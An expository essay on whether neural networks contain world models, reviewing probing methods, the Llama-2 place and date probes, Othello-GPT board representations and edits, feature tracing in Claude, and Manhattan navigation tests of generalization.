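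Li and colleagues use an example from a 2017 study of a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable as accurately as the best methods built for that purpose. Here the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, φ₁ is a person's judgement of the reviewer's mood, and g just reads that neuron's activation.

### Why the readout has to be simple

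Both φ₁ and g must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. Otherwise one could pick any g, call its results M, and define φ₁ as whatever makes the equation true. Every network would pass, so passing would give no information about the network.

Even when M is something sensible, we may be able to read it out only because g computes it. Suppose a network's activations are just a copy of the list of moves. A sufficiently complicated g could replay the game and output the counter's square. We would then learn only that the network had preserved the information, not that it kept track of the counter.

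*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a similar result for a stricter method, in which researchers match the steps of an algorithm to a network's activations and test the match with interventions. If the matching function can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm matches any network perfectly under mild conditions. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks.

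Most researchers therefore use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum. For φ₁, Li and colleagues suggest allowing only functions that a person can understand, though they admit this is vague.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe does by itself. They were probing ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and trained the probe to predict those tags instead. Nothing about language connects a word with its random tag, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. They define

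selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points, but it made the probe much better at memorizing random tags.

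*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. But control tasks aren't decisive. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that randomizing the labels doesn't guarantee that the activations contain nothing that helps predict them. Control tasks also can't show where the information in a network came from, since a probe might memorize nothing and still find only what could have been read from the input.

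### What the input and the output already contain

Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if there is no comparably simple function h of the input x such that h(x) = g(f₁(x)).

The corridor game fails this condition. If "right" counts as 1 and "left" as −1, the counter's square is 1 plus the sum of the moves, because the counter starts on square 1 and never makes an illegal move. That is a linear function of the input, so none of the three systems has a learned world model, not even System C.

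A small change to the rules would fix this. Suppose players may call "left" at the left end, and the counter then stays where it is. Then "left, right" ends on square 2, "right, left" on square 1, "right, right" on square 3 and "left, left" on square 1. Any weighted sum of the moves plus a constant must give the first two sequences the same total as the last two. But the squares add up to 3 for the first two and 4 for the last two, so no linear function of the moves gives the right square every time. If a linear probe can read the square from a network's activations, the network has therefore done some of the computation.

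They call a world model "emergent" if no simple function of the output gives it either. It is no surprise to find sentiment in the activations of a network trained to judge the sentiment of reviews. The corridor game barely passes this test, because the correct output is the same on squares 2 and 3.

Li and colleagues' main example of a model that may not be learned is geography. Suppose someone counts how often each pair of words appears close together in a large collection of text. Every word then has a row of counts, and the rows for two Polish cities will probably look more alike than the rows for a Polish city and a Peruvian one. After some compression, linear functions of these rows already give a rough picture of many things, including social structures and geography. If a network received these counts as input, we would learn little about what the network had done by finding a map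 in its activations. Li and colleagues therefore think more work is needed to show that the map Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2 was learned.

But Llama-2 receives a place name as input, not a table of counts. The counts summarize the text used to train it. So the information could be "already there" in the name or in the statistics of the training text, and each possibility needs a different test.

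### Reading places and dates from Llama-2

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names, each with a known location or date. They ran every name through three Llama-2 models and several smaller models from the Pythia family, and recorded the activations at the last token of the name. Then they fitted a linear probe at each layer and tested it on names that weren't used to fit it.

They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances from the average, so it is negative when predictions are worse than guessing the average. The scores below come from a layer 60 per cent of the way through the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

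| What the probe predicts | Names | R², 7 billion | R², 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location, places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location, places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
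| Publication date, newspaper headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's location before giving the name made little or no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw an important weakness in this evidence. If Llama-2 recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country is from its own training examples and put every place at the centre of its country. The result would look like a map, but the information about where the countries are would be in the probe rather than in Llama-2.

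To check this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right position relative to others but at the wrong coordinates. They took this as weak evidence that Llama-2 has its own layout of places and that the probe memorizes how to convert it to latitude and longitude, but acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional labels could also explain the result.

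They also found single neurons that tracked location or date. Fixing the value of one such neuron changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a famous song, film and book came out. This is evidence that the model uses the information, which this criterion doesn't require.

### Cities in the Atlantic

The abstract that Marcus attacked said that language models learn "literal world models". It now says they have "basic ingredients of a world model", which is closer to what the probes show.

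Marcus, who thinks correlations are no substitute for a causal model, pointed out that the published map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean. His collaborator Davis added that the map's longitudes run from −180 to 180 degrees without the two ends meeting. Davis also offered to bet that if someone asked the model how far a misplaced city was from a correctly placed one, the answer wouldn't depend on where the map had put the misplaced city.

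The Atlantic cities are weaker evidence than they seem. A probe fitted to minimize squared error averages over the possible locations, so if a name could belong to a town in Ohio or a town in England, its prediction may well be in the ocean. The researchers also chose the flat scale for longitude when they fitted the probe. Davis's bet is a better test, but it tests whether the model uses the map.

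The most important objection here is that the finding wasn't new. Marcus cited work from 2009 and 2017 that had recovered geography from text with older techniques, and he pointed out that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin often appear in sentences about Texas. Gurnee and Tegmark had in effect already replied that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But they didn't try the older techniques on their much larger set of names.

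### The same test on plain word statistics

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, has now done so, using the world places and the historical figures. He replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors and kept the same division of names and kind of linear probe. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers, 300 in this case, that summarizes which words a given word tends to appear near. A name's vector is the average of the vectors for its words, and no network processes the name.

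R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death, depending on which of three sets of vectors he used. His own probes on the smallest Llama-2 model reached 0.87 and 0.78. So word statistics alone contain a good deal of this information, but Llama-2's activations contain more.

Two places with the same name get the same averaged vector. Barenholtz therefore also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, so that each city called Paris has its own. The next table covers only names with such a vector.

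| Source of the probe's input | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places (km) | R², year of death | Median error, deaths (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Static vectors for articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

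The comparison isn't entirely fair to the language models, which have to identify which Paris is meant from the name alone. R² also doesn't show the full difference in accuracy, since Pythia and the article vectors get about the same R² for places but Pythia's median error is half as large.

A predictor that is given only a place's country, and predicts the average location of places there, gets an R² of 0.96, higher than Llama-2's probe. So a high score is possible without information about where places are within a country. Llama-2's probe did poorly within countries, where the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35, though for the averaged GloVe vectors it was only 0.06.

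Llama-2's activations do contain some geography within countries, even though this result seems to confirm the worry about country labels. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that could be predicted from a place's country and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so the original probe had made little use of this finer geography. Part of it is in the static vectors too.

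When he left a whole continent out of the probe's training, the probe scored below zero on every source of vectors or activations. It should have done better if they contained a map. But if Gurnee and Tegmark are right that the probe has to memorize how to convert the model's layout into coordinates, a probe trained without any Australian places may fail on them even if the layout is there.

Why should word counts contain a map at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that how often two place names appear together depends on the distance between the places, apart from how common each name is:

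Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ · Pⱼ · C(dᵢⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that names i and j appear near each other, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the separate names, and C is some function of the distance dᵢⱼ. They prove that if this holds for evenly spaced items, the main directions of variation in the word vectors are waves that run across the map. The slowest waves change gradually from one side to the other, so a weighted sum of them gives a rough coordinate, and adding faster waves makes it more precise. For the 48 contiguous US states, the patterns they calculated from this assumption agreed well with those in word vectors and large language models.

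The same idea explains why the vectors for the months form a circle. The circle remained even after every case of two months appearing together was deleted from the statistics, because words like "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season and carry enough information to put the months in order. This supports part of the argument from prediction, since it shows how a hidden fact about the world can leave traces throughout the text. But it also shows that a very simple method can pick up those traces.

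### Computed or inherited

To find out what a network's own processing adds, researchers can compare its activations with what goes into its first layer. Llama-2 begins by replacing each token with a fixed vector. When Barenholtz averaged these input vectors over a name, a probe got 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at a later layer. This is close to the test that the "learned" condition calls for, because each token makes a fixed contribution whatever the other tokens are. By that test, some of Llama-2's map is already in the input vectors and some comes from processing the name. (Training produced the input vectors too, so even that part isn't in the bare letters.)

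Researchers can also compare a trained network with an untrained one, as the beaker study did. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors and put an untrained network on top. A linear probe identified 96.3 per cent of parts of speech correctly from the untrained network and 96.6 per cent from ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy, training the layer made almost no difference, but the layer's selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that its probe depended less on recognizing individual words.

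*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this comparison to the world places. The experiment kept a language model's input vectors and randomized the layers above them 100 times. At the last layer, R² fell to about 0.38, so the networks still contained a rough map even though their randomized layers had learned nothing. The trained model scored about 25 standard deviations higher, which rules out chance but doesn't show that the difference is large. The paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight.

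The meaning of "emergent" also varies between papers. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "emergent" if it is in the weights of the trained layers, and part of its evidence is that a trained network does better than a randomized one. That is closer to what Li and colleagues call "learned", since their "emergent" is about the output. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether Llama-2's map is emergent only because they took the word's meaning from different papers.

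### What is left to dispute

If a world model is information that a probe can read, there is little room to dispute whether a language model has one. People might disagree about how high the probe's R² has to be, but they can choose a threshold and check whether the probe reaches it.

The two 2026 studies of word statistics show how much of the remaining argument can be about labels. Both trace much of the map to which words appear together. Karkada and colleagues write that language models develop "a form of perceptual grounding". Barenholtz's title refers to world properties without world models, though he doesn't claim that language models lack world models. It is hard to find an experimental result in either paper that the other contradicts.

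They could still disagree about whether a network computed its map or inherited it from the text. Everything in a text-only model comes from text in some way, so the factual question is what the network's processing adds to fixed word associations. In the smallest Llama-2 model, processing makes the map much more accurate, mostly by putting places in the right country, and modestly improves how places are arranged within countries. Barenholtz can't tell whether that gain comes from a richer record of word associations or from something of a different kind. He also didn't test larger models, so newer ones may be different.

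He recommends testing places whose described location conflicts with what their names and neighbours suggest. One could also keep the words the same and change only their order. Suppose a language model is given "Arvo is in Peru and Belto is in Norway. The mayor of Arvo", and then the same text with the two countries swapped. Both texts contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical. If the model has only fixed word associations, a probe on the final "Arvo" should give the same location both times. A change from South America to Scandinavia would mean that the model had computed the location from the sentence.

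## If a world model is information the network uses

Ben denied that System A has a world model because its record of the counter's square makes no difference to its answers. His definition must therefore exclude records that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues describe how a real network could contain such a record. Its activations might fall into two groups, one containing a world model, with the later layers using only the other. A probe would find the model, but this wouldn't show how the network computes its output. They also point out that when a network has very many activations, some weighted sum of them may well match a simple fact about the world, even if the network never uses that fact.

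Information the network doesn't use is little help to engineers either, because they can control a network by editing what it represents only if the edit changes the output.

### Two conditions

The formal conditions add a link from the world model to the output. As before, f₂ is the part of the network that turns the activations z into the output, and g is the probe that reads the world model M from z. M is **causally complete** if there is a function φ₂ from M to the output such that

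φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z)

for all activations z. Anyone who knew the contents of M could then work out the output without looking at anything else in the network. Li and colleagues think this may be possible for small networks, such as the one that learned clock arithmetic, but they doubt that anyone will find a causally complete world model inside ChatGPT.

A **causal** world model only has to determine some aspect of the output. If h is a function that picks out this aspect, the condition is

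φ₂(g(z)) = h(f₂(z))

The aspect also has to vary from one input to another, since otherwise any M would meet the condition trivially. Their example is the neuron that tracked the mood of Amazon reviews. The researchers who found it also fixed its value while the network was writing. At zero the network wrote unfavourable text and at one it wrote favourable text, according to human readers. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, but it does affect the tone. (A 2019 paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, with results that Li and colleagues call unclear.)

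It matters that the equations cover all activations, not just those that arise in normal use. While System A plays normally, its record of the square and its answers are both correct. Since the square determines which moves are legal, every answer can be predicted from the record. The equation for causal completeness therefore holds even though A never uses the record. It fails only when someone changes the record, because A's answer then stays the same. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the condition on activations that no input would produce. Interventions can create such activations.

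### A network that has seen only moves

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the Othello research with a story in which something calls out legal moves in your game of Othello. You then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the exact state of the game. You conclude that the caller must be keeping track of the board and basing its calls on it. The seeds are good evidence that the caller keeps track of the board, but to find out whether it bases its calls on them, you would have to move a seed and see whether the calls change.

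In the 2022 Othello study, Li and colleagues did the equivalent with a neural network. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a row, column or diagonal between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so nobody can read the current colours directly from the list of moves.

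The network, Othello-GPT, is a small language model whose only words are the names of the 60 squares where players can move. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games drawn from a collection of about 140,000.

On new games, the version trained on random moves ranked an illegal move first only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorizing whole games can't explain this. Every game begins with one of four moves, and another network trained without any of the games that begin with one particular move still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent. Other openings can lead to some of the same positions, but the network receives only moves and not positions.

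They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers. A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time.

| Kind of probe | Untrained network (%) | Trained on championship games (%) | Trained on random games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| With one hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

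Only the probes with a hidden layer could accurately predict the board state from the network's activations. Such a probe can do some of the computing itself, but it was wrong about a quarter of the time on the untrained network, so training must have changed what the activations contain.

To test whether the network uses the board, the researchers picked one square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed from a white disc to a black one. They had to repeat the edit at five successive layers, because each layer also uses unedited activations and can partly undo the change. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted both the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it adds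 two errors.

Half of the 2,000 test cases were boards that no legal game can reach. The next table gives the average number of errors per case, along with results from a 2023 study that made simpler edits to the same network.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards (2022) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards (2022) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
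| Change a disc's colour (2023) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (2023) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's colour after move 30 (2023) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

An average of 0.12 errors means about one misplaced move in every 17 edits. The unreachable boards are the most convincing part of the experiment. The network's moves fitted them at least as well as the reachable ones. Because no game leads to these boards, this result counts against the suspicion that an edit only makes the activations look like those from some other familiar game.

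Li and colleagues also altered the squares one at a time and measured how far the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the version trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. So if h picks out the most probable moves, the represented board is a causal world model by the 2025 definition. It also almost completely determines those moves.

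### Mine and yours

The 2022 study concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by classifying each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours", rather than by colour. A linear probe classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly this way, compared with 75 per cent by colour.

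Arithmetic explains the difference. Let d be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then d × t is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can read d, but it can't multiply d by t to get the colour.

The discovery made editing much easier. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers, the probe's direction for "mine", to the activations at each layer. This worked as well as the stepwise method. Baldwin (2024) recreated the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reported nearly perfect edits.

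Nanda and colleagues used the weights that the 2022 study had published, so the network hadn't changed. But someone who allows only linear probes would have had to say in 2022 that it had no world model of the board, and a year later that it had one. That person would have been wrong in 2022 about what a linear probe could find, because the network didn't represent the board the way a person would naturally describe it. A failed probe is therefore fairly weak evidence that the information is missing.

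### A bag of heuristics

If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, midway through the game, the correct moves often appeared first. They saw the same trend when they required only 90 per cent of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule about its neighbours might be enough. But edits to the board still changed the network's moves at this stage, as the last row of the table shows. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of working out legal moves.

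jylin04 and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on an internet forum, tried to work out how the network gets from moves to a board and from the board to legal moves. They found evidence of many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. One of them is roughly this: if a player has moved to A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, treat B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be "theirs". That is often right, because a new disc at A4 can capture the discs beside it. But the rule doesn't check whose discs were on B4 and C4, so it sometimes misfires, and the network then takes more layers to get those squares right.

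The step from the board to the moves is similarly piecemeal. Of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, jylin04 and colleagues found that neurons in three of the network's layers together detected 75.2 per cent almost perfectly, with each neuron covering one or more patterns for a single move. When they switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the associated move fell by 1.5 per cent on average, and the probabilities of other moves hardly changed. In the last layer, switching them off raised the associated move's probability by 15 per cent, so those neurons lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers think this may help to spread the probability evenly over the legal moves, which is the best strategy when the training games are random.

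They also found neurons that respond mainly to how many moves have been played. Corners and edges are more often legal late in the game, so the move number alone helps predict which moves are legal. Their best guess is that the whole algorithm is "just a bag of independent heuristics", though they can't rule out that the network has learned a compact algorithm as well.

### How the board and the heuristics fit together

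These findings don't contradict the results of the edits. The definition of a world model requires that g can read the board from the activations, but not that f₁ compute the board in any particular way. A thousand rules that are each sometimes wrong can together produce a board that is nearly always right, which the network can then use.

A comment on the forum post explains why a network like this might need such rules. A person following the game would update the previous board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this because it finishes working out each board only in its later layers, and its earlier layers can't use that result when they process the next move. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, it has to estimate the whole board from partial results. Rules that are usually right may be a sensible way to do that, and the commenter couldn't think of an obviously better one.

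A rule that helps the network compute the board state affects its moves through that board state. A neuron that detects a pattern on the board is part of how the network uses the board state. Only a rule that bypasses the board state, such as one based on the move number, is a rival explanation of the network's moves, and even that is compatible with a causal world model as long as the model isn't the only thing that determines the moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which looks for neurons that follow rules, still describes the network as updating a model of the board and using it to predict legal moves.

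"Othello-GPT has a world model" and "Othello-GPT is a bag of heuristics" can therefore both be true. Someone who accepts all of these results might still object to the word "model" because they expect a model to consist of a few general rules, but that objection would be verbal. How often the network outputs moves without using its internal board is a factual question. When it outputs an illegal move, for instance, researchers could check whether the move would be legal on the board that the probe reads. If so, the network probably got the board wrong and then used it correctly. If not, the mistake happened somewhere else.

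### Other networks that learned Othello

All of this concerns one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2 and Mistral, on the same games. When trained on all the random games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. It would have stayed below 0.2 per cent if the second move had been as reliable as the first.

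Yuan and Søgaard were wary of probes because they can pick up accidental correlations. They took the activations of two models on the same games, found the linear transformation that best matched one set to the other, and measured how similar the results were, with scores from 69 to 97 per cent. They also found examples in which the square that a model represented as most similar to its preferred move was next to that move on the board. They think these results are considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

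It is stronger evidence that different models learn something in common. But what they share might include the move number or the same shortcuts, as well as the board. The models that Yuan and Søgaard compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage they chose illegal moves 24 to 38 per cent of the time on the random games. And a similarity score doesn't show whether either model uses what they share. If a world model has to be information the network uses, the edits from 2022 and 2023 are still the better evidence.

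### From Othello to Dallas

Nobody can list everything in the world that an ordinary language model would have to represent, as one can list the 64 squares of a game board. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single fact, that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

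To find out, they built an approximate copy of the model that uses 30 million "features", components that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They traced which features activated which, and found a group of features for Texas between the features for Dallas and those for saying "Austin". This was only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it there by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features they had found using a version of the sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

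Other edits had equally specific effects. Suppressing the features for Dallas made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give words that weren't capitals. These results would be very surprising if the Texas features merely happened to be active whenever the answer was "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, they think the method's account captures only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The one-quarter figure doesn't measure how often the swaps succeed. Some swaps had to be applied more strongly than others, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state. Some of the changes they measured inside the model follow automatically from how they made the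 edit, so they regard the changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

They also found a "shortcut" alongside the route through Texas. The swap shows that the Texas features can determine the answer, but not how much the model would have depended on them without interference.

### What a successful edit leaves open

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that replacing activations lets researchers make "definitive causal claims", but these claims can be narrower than they sound. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a language model acting as an agent that had to track a file's lock value. A probe could read the value almost perfectly from the activations at the last token. For 120 pairs of prompts that differed in the value, the researchers then replaced activations from one prompt with those from the other. Changing the activations along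 a single direction worked about as well as replacing all of them at that token, while changing them along random directions had no effect. But the paper warns that this doesn't mean the model relies only on that direction.

To see why the warning matters, suppose that another system for the corridor game, System D, has both A's table and B's record of the square. It uses the record when it has one and the table when it doesn't. If a researcher changes the record, D's answer changes just as B's would. But if the researcher deletes the record, B can't answer at all, while D still gives correct answers for up to six moves. So a successful swap doesn't show whether a system is like B or like D. To find out, the researcher also has to remove the information and see what the system can still do.

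Anthropic (2026) has tried something like this with a set of patterns in Claude's activations that it calls the J-space. Its researchers report that these patterns play a causal role in some reasoning tasks and that the model can use them flexibly. For example, once the pattern for France is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally and lost only what they call "higher-order cognitive functions". They conclude that the J-space isn't involved in most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar.

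The model may use the same fact in two ways. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an experiment on how a model uses the fact that a text is in Spanish. One route seems to support automatic processing of the language, while another lets the model report the language and reason about it. The experiment's intervention disrupted only the second route. Whether the model "uses" the information that the text is in Spanish therefore depends on which use is meant.

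The form of a question can also affect whether a model appears to use information. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe could read the direction of a causal relation from a model's activations with at least 94 per cent accuracy. Three chat models answered almost perfectly when choosing between options labelled A and B, but could be confidently wrong when they had to answer "yes" or "no", even though their activations still contained the information. Someone who had tried only yes-or-no questions might have concluded that the models did not use the information.

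Li and colleagues call a world model local if it affects the output only for some range of inputs, and they suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. Their example is the beaker study, which found evidence that a model used the represented state for texts about beakers, but no evidence that this state mattered for other texts.

### Two meanings of "causal"

One could object to the Othello and Texas examples because a probe finds only a correlation between the activations and the world. Successful edits answer that objection. Marcus made a different objection when he wrote that correlations aren't "causal, semantic models". He wants a model *of* causes, which a robot could use to predict what will happen if it drops a glass. In the 2025 definition, a causal world model is one that affects the network's output, and it needn't represent any causes. Representations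 of a reviewer's mood and of the state that contains Dallas both qualify. Marcus could accept that Claude has a causal world model of US states in this sense and still deny that it has a causal model in his.

Ben also has to choose whether a language model has a world model when the represented state affects some of its answers, or only when it affects most of them. That is a choice about what "world model" means. Researchers would still have to measure how many of the model's answers depend on the represented state, and they can't do that with examples chosen because the method worked. They would have to pick ordinary prompts at random, remove the represented fact in each case, and count how often the answer gets worse.

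## If a world model must hold in cases the network was not trained on

Carla said that only System C had a world model, because it kept giving right answers after the sixth move. Researchers can apply her criterion without looking inside a network, because it depends only on how the system does on cases unlike those in its training.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't check whether a world model holds outside the range of the training cases. Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing, so the test cases come from the same range as the training cases. If that range is narrow enough, a look-up table can pass by storing nearly all the cases in it.

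A program that stores nothing about a game can still make legal moves almost every time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game like Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. Suppose each column has room for 1,000 discs, and a program picks a column at random without looking at the game. Its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full. Anyone who counted only legal moves would think the program had an almost perfect grasp of the board.

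Vafa and colleagues also prove that a network would have recovered the rules completely if it were right about every next move in every position. But a network that is right 99 per cent of the time may not have recovered 99 per cent of the rules, since all its mistakes may come in the few positions where the rules make a difference.

### Two tests with two columns

They study worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules about which moves are legal in each state and where they lead. Street maps and board games are examples. A theorem from the 1950s guarantees that, for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. The sequence may be long, so checking one move at a time can miss the difference. They propose two tests:

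- **Compression:** after two histories that lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations.
- **Distinction:** after two histories that lead to different states, the network should allow different continuations, and they should be the right ones.

A small invented example shows how the tests work. There are two columns, left (L) and right (R), and each has room for three discs. After an opening move of L or R, both columns are still open, so the two positions have the same legal next moves. But the continuation LLL is legal after R and illegal after L, because the left column then has room for only two more discs. Ten continuations are legal after R but become illegal after L at their last move: LLL, three with four moves, and six with five moves.

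Suppose a program treats a column as full only if the last three moves all went into it. It correctly allows LLL after R and rejects it after L. But it allows the other nine continuations after both openings, so it finds only one of the ten real differences, and its **recall** is 0.1. Its **precision**, the share of the differences it finds that are real, is 1.

The program also fails the compression test. The openings LR and RL lead to the same position, with one disc in each column, so LLL is illegal after either. The program rejects LLL after RL but allows it after LR because it relies on the order of the moves.

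A program that allowed every move would get a perfect score on the compression test, since it treats all positions alike, but its recall on the distinction test would be zero. So a network has to do well on both tests.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa said in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that the researchers needed "test beds where we know what the world model is." One was Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote out routes between them as compass directions. Then they trained networks to predict the next direction, given the start, the destination and the turns so far.

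They made three sets of training routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps whose distances they had altered at random to imitate traffic, and random walks through the streets. For pairs of start and destination that weren't in the training data, between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. In the next table, 1 is a perfect score.

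| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks have a world model by Ann's definition, because a linear probe can nearly always read the current intersection from their activations. But their predictions about where someone can go from there often differ depending on how the person arrived.

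The low recall of the first two networks is partly due to how the researchers scored them. They counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1 per cent. We should expect a network trained on shortest paths to give a legal but pointless turn less than that, even if it has the map right. This doesn't explain the poor compression scores for shortest paths, since the best way to continue from an intersection doesn't depend on how one got there.

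The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route couldn't be drawn otherwise. The map for the network trained on random walks still had streets running in directions that contradicted their labels, and streets that would have to pass over others. The researchers then took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the network wasn't just using the right map and making occasional random errors.

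Then they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn picked at random, and the network had to carry on from there. The next table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
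| Shortest paths with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The networks trained on shortest paths are a clear example of near-perfect accuracy on familiar cases that doesn't extend to unfamiliar ones. A person with a map of Manhattan, by contrast, could still find their way after one wrong turn.

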